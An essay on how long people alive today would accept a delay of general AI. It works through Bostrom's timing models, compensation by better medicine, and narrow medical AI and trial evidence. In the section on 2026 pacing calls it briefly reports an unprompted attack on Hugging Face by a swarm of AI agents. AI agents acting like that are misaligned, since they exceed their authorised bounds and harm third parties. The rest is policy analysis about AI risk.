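# What could be offered to present people in return for a slower path to general AI

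## What a delay of general AI costs the living and gains for the future

Several companies are trying to build general AI, which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. If they lose control of it, it might kill everyone, and a later launch would give researchers more time to lower that risk. If the launch goes well, general AI might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and an earlier launch would then have saved some of the people who died during the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), puts the world's death toll at 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. The daily figure is an upper limit on the lives lost to each day of delay, because it assumes that the launch succeeds and that the new medicine could have prevented every one of those deaths.

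Many advocates of delaying general AI appeal to the future of humanity as a whole. But people alive now would bear the losses from a delay, and the old and the ill would lose the most. This raises the question of whether advocates could offer the living something in return, such as better medicine in the meantime or a share of the income from AI.

### Whose interests count

How long a delay is worthwhile depends partly on facts, such as how quickly safety research progresses, and partly on the moral question of how much future people should count. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, should weigh heavily in today's choices. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, which in practice means people alive now.

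One argument for counting only the living starts from the fact that any large policy changes who has children with whom and when, so different policies lead to different sets of future people. Somebody born under one policy can't complain that another would have been better for them, because under the other they would never have existed. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, and the absence of later generations is no further loss because nobody suffers it.

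*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) works out what each view implies about the speed of technological progress. It first estimates the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an argument for maximum speed, at least for a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible.

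Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. A year's delay therefore loses less than a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, which gives the paper's best-known result, that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. ("Existential risk" covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.) The result holds only if the value of a future grows with the number of good lives in it and later lives count for about as much as earlier ones. Longtermists often cite the paper more for its conclusion about risk than for its opening about delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *astronomical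 waste*, writers who use the phrase typically mean the loss from humanity failing to spread, or spreading badly, rather than from its spreading late.

In the same paper, Bostrom reaches a different answer for person-affecting views. If nobody now alive could live long enough to enjoy the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. Bostrom calls that a large disaster, but one in the same range as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be one major cause among several. However, he thinks it unreasonable to give less than about a 1% chance to the possibility that some living people will survive to share in that future. If they might, the living have an enormous stake in reaching it themselves, and Bostrom writes that "it is crucial that extant people be saved". So while a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, a person-affecting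 utilitarian has to weigh the chance of dying in a catastrophe against the chance of dying of old age before that future arrives.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. At 170,000 deaths a day, about that many people die in sixteen months. By this rough estimate, somebody who counts only the living would accept a delay of something like a year or two for that reduction in risk, while a total utilitarian would accept ten million years. The estimate treats all deaths as equal losses. It also somewhat overstates the harm of waiting, because some of those who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. Both views support a short delay that makes AI much safer.

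### The surgery analogy and the 97% figure

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build general AI to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. He thinks critics of AI development are wrong to compare it to Russian roulette, because a person can avoid the danger of roulette by declining to play, while people who decline to build general AI will still die of other causes. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with the daily risk of death gradually rising. The patient might die during the operation, but will gain many years in better health if it works. Whether and when to operate depends on such things as the patient's attitude to risk and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available later.

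I̶t is a good analogy for the stakes and a worse one for the decision.

The heart patient chooses for himself, whereas launching general AI affects everyone at once, including people who would rather wait. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable.

Bostrom's first model is a bare choice between launching now and never launching. It has two inputs:

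- Without general AI, the average person has 40 years left. This is life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded.
- After a successful launch, medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40. Launching comes out ahead when

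(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. At that risk, the simple model still clearly favors launching, which gives 700 expected years of life against 40 without it, though most people would call the risk intolerable.

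The general rule is x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The threshold moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching wins |
| --- | --- |
| 1,400 years, every year counting the same | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 67% |
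| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3%, each twice as good as a year now | 72% |

The discounted rows add the 3% rate from Bostrom's later models to both m₀ and m₁. Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is, and at 3% the last centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing. With this discount, launching is no longer worth the risk at Irving's 50%, but it becomes worthwhile again if life after the launch is twice as good. For someone with Irving's estimate, the answer therefore depends mostly on judgments outside AI safety, namely how much they value distant years and how good they expect those years to be.

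In the simple model, a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying immediately is also a fair bet. Bostrom points out that few people would take it, and in his later models extra years are worth less the more years a person already has. He borrows a modest rate of diminishing value from health economics, which by itself lowers the 97% figure only to about 93%.

Two omissions matter more for the question of delay. The model has no option to wait and launch later at lower risk, which is the option nearly everyone is arguing about. It also leaves out medical progress in the world without general AI, where it holds life expectancy at 40 years. If other advances raised that to 400 years, the threshold would drop to 71%.

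A reader of the paper also raised a moral objection with Bostrom. In this arithmetic, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second deal monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, since the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that he meant 97% only as the point up to which launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not as an acceptable risk. He added that there may be reasons to regard killing people at random differently from letting technology proceed, even where the expected outcomes match. That seems fair, but he is conceding that life expectancy alone can't settle the matter.

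### The calls to slow down in 2026

Until recently the leading AI companies had not jointly endorsed a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, endorsed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He takes the harm of waiting seriously, since he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thinks that even an extra year or two spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among companies in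 democracies, then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the main strategic objection, raised by the former Trump official David Sacks and others, that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. By 16 September, the industry was split over the idea, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

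People who favour slowing AI development disagree about how much to slow it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes, from a pause, which halts it, and complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to make room for a deal with China.

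Other opponents speak for people now alive. Bostrom had already reversed the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by remarking that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes the same reversal and also argues that AI progress depends on huge investment and will be hard to restart once a pause has broken its momentum. If that's right, a delay planned for two years could last for decades, and far more people would die waiting than its supporters expected.

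When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay for existing people is usually a single-digit number of years, unless the risk starts very high and safety progress is slow. This conclusion is milder than one would expect from the 97% figure. Amodei's delay of a year or two fits that range for many starting risks, but Lifland's delay of many years often would not. Present people would have the most reason to ask for something in return for a delay that long.

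### What a concession could change

A concession here means something present people receive in return for delay, other than a change of pace. Bostrom hinted at the idea in a reply to readers of his 2026 paper, where he wrote that progress in cryonics, or better still in longevity medicine, would lengthen the timeline that is best for existing people. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Longevity medicine aims to slow or reverse ageing.

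In one example from the paper, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without general AI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. The first five years would carry the usual risk of death and the other 45 a tenth of it, so the whole wait would be about as deadly as nine and a half years are today. People could choose the launch date before the better medicine arrived, as long as they were confident it was coming.

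A yearly government dividend for everyone, paid for as long as the delay lasted, would make the years of waiting more pleasant, but just as many people would die in them. If a launch has an even chance of succeeding, launching now offers a person 700 expected years of life. The world's average chance of dying is about 1 in 130 a year, so a year's wait that brings no gain in safety would lose the average person 700/130 of those years, or a little over five. To make up for that, the dividend would have to make one year of waiting as good as five ordinary years. A treatment that halved the death rate would halve the loss, even for someone with no use for more money.

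The contrast is greatest for people who value a year in the distant future as much as next year. Those who discount the future lose less by dying before the launch, so a smaller payment would satisfy them. The two kinds of concession can also overlap, since people can spend a dividend on medical care. The dividend then makes the delay less deadly to the extent that the treatment works, and compensates for the deaths that remain.

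The disagreement is partly about whether present people are owed anything. Some opponents of a compulsory delay liken it to holding a surgeon at gunpoint while the patient dies, which would mean that compensation is owed. Supporters reply that the disease kills the patient and that nobody has a right to a cure that doesn't exist yet. On that view, a concession is a way to get present people to agree to the delay, and its size depends on what they would accept.

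## How lower death rates lengthen the delay that present people would accept

With better medicine, fewer people would die during a delay, so people alive now should be willing to wait longer. Calculating how much longer requires a model in which the launch date can vary. Bostrom gives one in an appendix to his 2026 paper, and it is short enough to derive in full.

### The timing model

The model takes an average person alive today and finds the launch date that gives that person the most expected years of life. It keeps m₀ (background mortality, or the yearly chance of dying before the launch) and m₁ (the same chance after a successful launch) from the simple model, and adds two inputs:

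- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes.

The model uses continuous time, so it converts g to a rate, r = −ln(1 − g). After a delay of t years, the risk at launch is p₀e^(−rt), and a person's chance of surviving until launch is e^(−m₀t).

Expected life then has two parts. People live for some time before the launch, on average (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ years, which is a little less than t because some of them die on the way. Those who reach the launch and survive it live for another 1/m₁ years on average. The total is

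E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The best delay is the one at which a little more waiting stops adding to E. Differentiating gives

E′(t) = e^(−m₀t) × [1 − m₀/m₁ + p₀(m₀ + r)e^(−rt)/m₁].

The factor in front never reaches zero, so the bracket must. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives the risk at which present people would want to launch:

p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

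Solving for t gives the preferred delay:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The formula for risk at launch doesn't include the starting risk p₀, so somebody who thinks the risk today is 90% and somebody who thinks it is 30% should launch at the same level of risk, though the first has to wait longer to reach it. Roughly, people should keep waiting while another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a larger proportion than their chance of dying in that year.

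### An example with a 20% risk

This example uses m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the same death rates that produced the 97% figure. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (r ≈ 0.105), the preferred launch comes when the risk has fallen to (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), or 18.6%. That takes 0.7 years, about eight months.

The acceptable delay is so short because the gain and the loss from waiting are almost equal at the start. A year of safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, which raises the chance of a successful launch by one part in forty, from 80% to 82%. The chance of dying during that year is also one in forty.

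For the same reason, present people don't lose much by waiting somewhat longer than they would like. The eight-month delay gives 1,121 expected years of life, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch. A five-year delay gives 1,094, a loss of about 2%, and a ten-year delay gives 1,023, a loss of about 9%. A reader of Bostrom's paper, who coded the model independently, calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years in this example.

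If better medicine halves background mortality from the first day of the delay, the risk at launch falls to 10.0% and the preferred delay grows to 6.6 years. Halving mortality adds about six years, a little less than the time safety work takes to halve the risk. This rule of thumb works whenever background mortality is well above m₁ and well below r.

| Cut in background mortality | Preferred delay | Risk at launch | Break-even delay |
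| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7 years | 18.6% | 0.7 years |
| 25% | 3.0 years | 14.5% | 6.5 years |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 10.0% | 15.7 years |
| 75% | 13.2 years | 5.0% | 40 years |

The break-even delay is the longest delay that present people could accept in return for better medicine without being worse off than under their best launch date without it. In each row with a cut in mortality, it is more than twice the preferred delay, which leaves a lot of room for bargaining. With mortality halved, present people would choose to wait 6.6 years, but they could agree to 15 and still be better off than without the better medicine.

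Present people would break even on a five-year delay if mortality fell by about 19%, and on a ten-year delay if it fell by about 37%. In the five-year case, safety work raises the chance of success from 80% to 88%, a relative gain of about a tenth, but at ordinary mortality almost 12% of people die before the launch. The 19% cut lowers that share to just under 10%.

These delays are still much shorter than many longtermists would want. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) applies the same kind of rule to humanity's survival, replacing the yearly chance of death with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 20%, that takes 29 years. For present people to break even on a 29-year delay, mortality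 would have to be about two thirds lower throughout.

### The death rate is too high for short delays

A yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, but the actual number is about 62 million. Bostrom chose the rate because it gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. But the model requires a constant rate, while real people mostly die when they are old, so it puts far too many deaths in the first few years.

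At the actual death rate of about 0.76% a year, present people would prefer to wait 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is an overestimate, because the death rate of the people alive today will rise as they age. But the decision depends on the death rate at the time, which would have to double to about 1.5% within five years before the average person wanted to launch sooner than that. On these numbers, the average person would need no compensation for a five-year delay, though the old and the ill do face death rates of 2.5% and higher.

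The extra delay from halving mortality is more stable. At a constant 0.76%, halving mortality lengthens the preferred delay from about 11 to 19 years, an increase of about seven years, compared with six in the base example. The model is therefore safer to use for estimating how much delay a concession adds than for estimating how much delay present people want without one.

The length of life after a successful launch matters less, provided it is long. If success meant that nobody ever died again, the preferred delay in the base example would shrink only from eight months to five. If success gave people just 60 more years, they would wait about 11 years. If mortality were also halved, they would have 80 more years without any launch, and so no reason to risk one for a longer life.

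### How fast safety work reduces the risk

The other uncertain input is g, the share of the risk that safety work removes each year, which nobody has measured. If g is only 1%, present people facing a 20% risk would launch immediately, even if their mortality were halved, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. If g is 50%, they would wait 2.6 years, and halving their mortality would add another year.

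Two recent models of AI pacing use even higher rates. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the later danger by about 64%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a reduction of 8.3% a month, or about 65% a year. But the monthly figure comes from fitting the model to an assumed outcome. The paper assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed and a 40% chance under stricter rules, treats those rules as a twelve-month pause, and calculates how productive safety research must be to account for the difference.

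With a rate that high, people in the base example would want to wait 2.1 years without any concession and 2.8 years with mortality halved. The medicine would add only about eight months. Lower mortality lengthens the delay most when safety work is slow, as long as it is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile in the first place. (Speeding up the safety work itself is a different kind of concession.)

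### When lower mortality adds no delay

An immediate launch gives (1 − p₀)/m₁ expected years of life. Background mortality isn't in that expression because nobody has to live through a wait. Better medicine therefore makes waiting more attractive without making an immediate launch less attractive, but it may not be enough to change the choice for people who think the risk is already low.

In the base example, waiting is the best choice only if the starting risk is above 18.6%. Halving mortality lowers that threshold to 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 15% would then switch from launching immediately to waiting almost four years. Someone who puts it at 5% would still prefer to launch immediately, because that gives 1,330 expected years, compared with 1,281 for a five-year delay with halved mortality. Below the threshold, every delay leaves the person worse off, so there is no break-even delay.

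Larger cuts in mortality would make some waiting the best choice. The cut would have to be about 75% if the starting risk is 5%, and about 93% if it is 1%.

In this model, people who share Geoffrey Irving's estimate of a 50% risk would wait 9.4 years with no concession, and 15.3 years if better medicine halved their mortality. But the people most likely to oppose a delay are those who think the risk is a few per cent, and halving their mortality gives them no reason to change their minds.

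### Discounting and better lives after the launch

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted for as much as next year. Bostrom's Appendix B adds a yearly discount rate, ρ, to both mortality rates. It cancels out in the difference between them but not in the denominator, so the risk at launch becomes

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

A higher discount rate makes it preferable to launch later, at a lower risk. With a 3% rate, the preferred delay in the base example is 2.6 years, or 8.7 years if mortality is halved.

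Discounting also reduces the concession needed to offset a delay. At a 3% discount rate, a five-year delay breaks even if mortality falls by about 6%, compared with 19% in the undiscounted model. For a ten-year delay, mortality must fall by about 22% instead of 37%.

Lower death rates lengthen the acceptable delay much less if life after the launch is better as well as longer. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, and the discount rate stays at 3%, present people would launch immediately at a 20% risk. Halving mortality would lengthen their preferred delay only to 0.8 years, and their break-even delay would be about 1.7 years, compared with 15.7 in the base example.

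Neither change does this alone. Without discounting, doubling the quality of later life still leaves a preferred delay of 6.3 years when mortality is halved. But impatient people who expect a much better life lose something each year they wait, even if they are certain to survive. Medicine doesn't make up for that loss, but a concession that made the wait more pleasant would reduce it. The right offer therefore depends partly on what people expect from a successful launch.

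### When the safety gains come early

The base example assumes that safety work removes the same share of the risk every year. Bostrom thinks progress would more likely be very fast at first, once a system capable of general AI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow down later as they ran out of easy problems.

He builds this into a more detailed model. In the version where such a system is available now, safety work reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. He also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good and that extra years have diminishing value.

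Bostrom then lets background mortality fall at the start of the pause from 1/40 to 1/1,400, a drop of 97%. His results for the best pause are:

| Risk at the start | Ordinary mortality, 3% discount | Mortality down 97%, 3% discount | Mortality down 97%, 1.5% discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
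| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

At a 20% starting risk and a 3% discount rate, preventing nearly all deaths does not lengthen the pause people would accept. Even at ordinary mortality, they would wait 1.3 years, because safety work in that period quickly cuts the risk to about 10%. Progress then slows, and another year of work would remove only about half a percentage point. Impatient people who expect a better life after the launch won't wait a year for that, even if they have almost no chance of dying during it.

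The figures 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety progress slows at those points. A fall in mortality lengthens the pause people would accept only if it is large enough to make them willing to wait past one of those points. That happens when the starting risk is 50% or more, or when people discount the future less.

Mortality could also rise, and Bostrom considers this more likely than a sharp fall around the time general AI becomes possible. New medicines need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world, while AI systems just short of general AI might already help people make biological weapons or contribute to a major war. If mortality doubled, the best pause at a 20% starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Protecting people from such dangers during a delay would therefore help keep a longer delay acceptable to them, as better medicine would.

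### Cures that people expect but don't yet have

An expected fall in mortality can lengthen the delay people prefer even before death rates drop, because people choosing a launch date care about their chances of surviving the whole wait. In Bostrom's example of a 50-year wait, about 79% of present people would live to see the launch if mortality fell by 90% after five years, compared with 29% if it stayed the same.

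In the base example, the best delay with that prospect is about 24 years. It gives present people 1,180 expected years of life, compared with 1,121 for launching after eight months. Even the full 50-year delay gives them 1,145, which is still more than they would get from the eight-month launch.

A delay of more than eight months but less than about seven years is worse than either choice. Launching after five years, just as the medicine arrives, gives only 1,094 expected years, because people have already waited through the dangerous period and give up the safe one that follows. If a government offers future cures in exchange for a delay, a compromise of a few years could leave present people worse off than no delay.

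The date of the cure also matters a great deal. In the base example, waiting is better than an early launch only if a 90% fall in mortality arrives within about seven years, or a 50% fall within about three, because too many people would die waiting for a later one.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if people aren't certain that the medicine will work. Suppose they find out after five years whether the 90% fall has happened, and launch immediately if it hasn't. They lose about 27 expected years of life if the medicine fails and gain about 60 if it works, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above roughly 31%.

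Bostrom describes a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline, and in his calculation he treats this as a 90% fall in the death rate. The two can differ, because a drug that only slowed ageing would leave an 80-year-old with roughly the death rate of an 80-year-old for many years. Medicine would have to undo damage that people already have to lower the death rate itself by 90%.

Another reader of the paper objected that Bostrom models how such a breakthrough would change the best launch date but never estimates how likely a breakthrough is. Bostrom does say that breakthroughs are more plausible if general AI is still several decades away. In the same discussion, he wrote that technical progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, though AI short of general AI might speed it up.

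## Speeding up medical AI while general AI is held back

Governments could give present people better medicine during a delay by slowing or stopping work on general AI while leaving biomedical AI unrestricted, or even funding more of it. Much biomedical AI is narrow, meaning that developers build it for one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, and it can't plan or act across domains. If narrow systems can deliver most of the cures that people hope to get from general AI, present people would lose much less by waiting.

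By itself, an exemption for medical AI only keeps the delay from slowing research that would have happened anyway. To push death rates below their current trend, governments would have to add something, such as research money, computing power or quicker trials.

### What four proposals would allow

In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He said he might allow one exception, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as it was not trained on internet text or to the level where it starts talking or planning. He would drop this exception if it complicated the ban. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, would probably qualify, but the assistants that help scientists read papers and plan experiments would not, because they are language models trained on internet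 text.

Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since drafted a treaty whose main rules depend on the size of a training run rather than its purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using today's AI, though Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up some beneficial capabilities.

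Some biology models are already over the limit. EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10^24 operations to train ESM3, which designs proteins, and the Arc Institute used about 2 × 10^24 for Evo 2, which models DNA. Successors to these models would need a special exception under the treaty. AlphaFold 2 took only roughly 3 × 10^21, so anyone could train a comparable model without permission. The treaty would also ban clusters of more than 16 top-end AI chips outside monitored facilities, which could force some university laboratories and biotechnology companies to move their computing elsewhere.

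The physicist Anthony Aguirre would leave more room for medical AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposes that developers build "tool AI" instead of general AI. He would forbid systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability (chapter *Engineering the future*). A system with only two of these could continue under careful control, so a very knowledgeable medical adviser would be allowed if scientists made the decisions. He also wants a national programme of investment in AI for science, so his proposal includes a subsidy as well as an exemption. The limit on autonomy is the weak point, because a user can often turn an adviser into an agent by adding a little software that carries out its advice.

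Only one of the four proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules. ESM3 and Evo 2 were trained with well under that number. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no exemption for medicine.

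Another clause could do medical AI more harm than the pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, says the bill lists six "precursor" traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. Roll Call lists the capacity to help design biological weapons as one of these traits. Software that designs a protein to block a toxin may also help someone design a toxin, so the clause could cover a drug-discovery model far below the size limit. The penalties run to 20 years in prison and, as Reason points out, apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. A cautious company might give up the research rather than risk a court deciding that the clause covers it.

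The bill has little chance in the present Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But any later law that bans dangerous capabilities will have the same problem with biology, and would need to include a licence for medical research.

### From target to patient

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, test it in cells and animals, and then test it in people in three phases. In the table, the times for the first two steps come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010). The other figures come from *Clinical Development Success Rates* (2021), in which the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, followed drugs from 2011 to 2020.

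| Step | Usual length | Drugs that pass | What narrow AI can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a compound for a known target | 4.5 years | | Propose and rank compounds, saving years |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | | Predict some toxic effects |
| Phase I: safety in a small group of people | 2.3 years | 52% | Supply safer compounds |
| Phase II: first test of whether it works | 3.6 years | 29% | Suggest better targets and suitable patients |
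| Phase III: large trial against a placebo or existing treatment | 3.3 years | 58% | Help find participants |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 91% | Draft and check documents |

Developing a drug takes about 16 years, and about 8% of drugs that enter phase I trials reach the market. Narrow AI has saved the most time in the search for a compound. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports finding both a target and a compound for a lung disease in 18 months. Saving three years would shorten development to 13 years, of which human trials and review would still take ten and a half.

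A cure that researchers start on at the beginning of a five- or ten-year delay will normally arrive after the delay ends. In the base example of the timing model, even a 90% fall in mortality had to come within about seven years to make waiting worthwhile. During a short delay, people would benefit mostly from drugs already in trials, new uses for old drugs, and software that hospitals can adopt quickly.

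### Results so far

Insilico's lung drug, rentosertib, is the best-documented case of AI finding both the target and the compound. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years of diagnosis. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

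That is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety. Insilico had chosen the compound in early 2021, more than four years before the results came out. The company's target-finding software also uses the text of scientific papers, so it might not have qualified for Yudkowsky's exception.

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined trial results for drugs from companies built around AI. Of the 24 drugs that had finished phase I, 21 had succeeded, or 88%, compared with the usual 52%. In phase II, 4 of 10 had succeeded. If both rates held and later stages went as usual, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would reach the market, more than double the normal share.

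The phase I result fits with AI being good at designing safe, well-behaved compounds. The phase II result is too uncertain to show that AI is better at choosing what to treat, because with only ten drugs the true success rate could be from about 12% to 74%. Most drug failures happen in phase II, usually because acting on the target doesn't help patients enough. Recursion, another company that relies on AI, dropped its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain in May 2025, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

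By the end of 2025 no regulator had approved a drug that AI had discovered and designed from scratch. The closest was probably zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In December Takeda reported that it had succeeded in two phase III trials. Its designers used simulations of molecular physics along with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Psoriasis also kills few people, so a drug for it would do little to reduce deaths during a delay.

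AI has already helped to save lives by finding new uses for old drugs. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. American regulators authorised it for emergency use nine months later. In RECOVERY, a British trial, 12% of hospital patients who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not. The drug reached patients quickly because chemists had designed it, and doctors had tested its safety, years before the pandemic.

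Diagnosis has the strongest trial evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44%.

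The trial measured cancer detection, not deaths. Breast cancer kills about 670,000 women a year, about 1% of all deaths. If better screening prevented a tenth of breast cancer deaths worldwide, total deaths would fall by about 0.1%. Saving radiologists' time could matter more, since many countries have too few radiologists to run a screening programme. Even here, the full results came almost five years after the trial began enrolling women in 2021.

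### Trials, manufacture and uptake

If AI produces candidate drugs faster than anyone can test them, most of the extra candidates will wait. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. The survey records scientists' own impressions, and many of the respondents work outside medicine, but testing was already the slowest part of drug development.

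For similar reasons, Bostrom doubts that systems just short of general AI would cut death rates quickly. That is a reason to put much of the subsidy into clinical trials, which governments have already shown they can speed up. The RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and by mid-June its results showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Its organisers kept the paperwork short, recruited through ordinary hospitals and compared several treatments at once.

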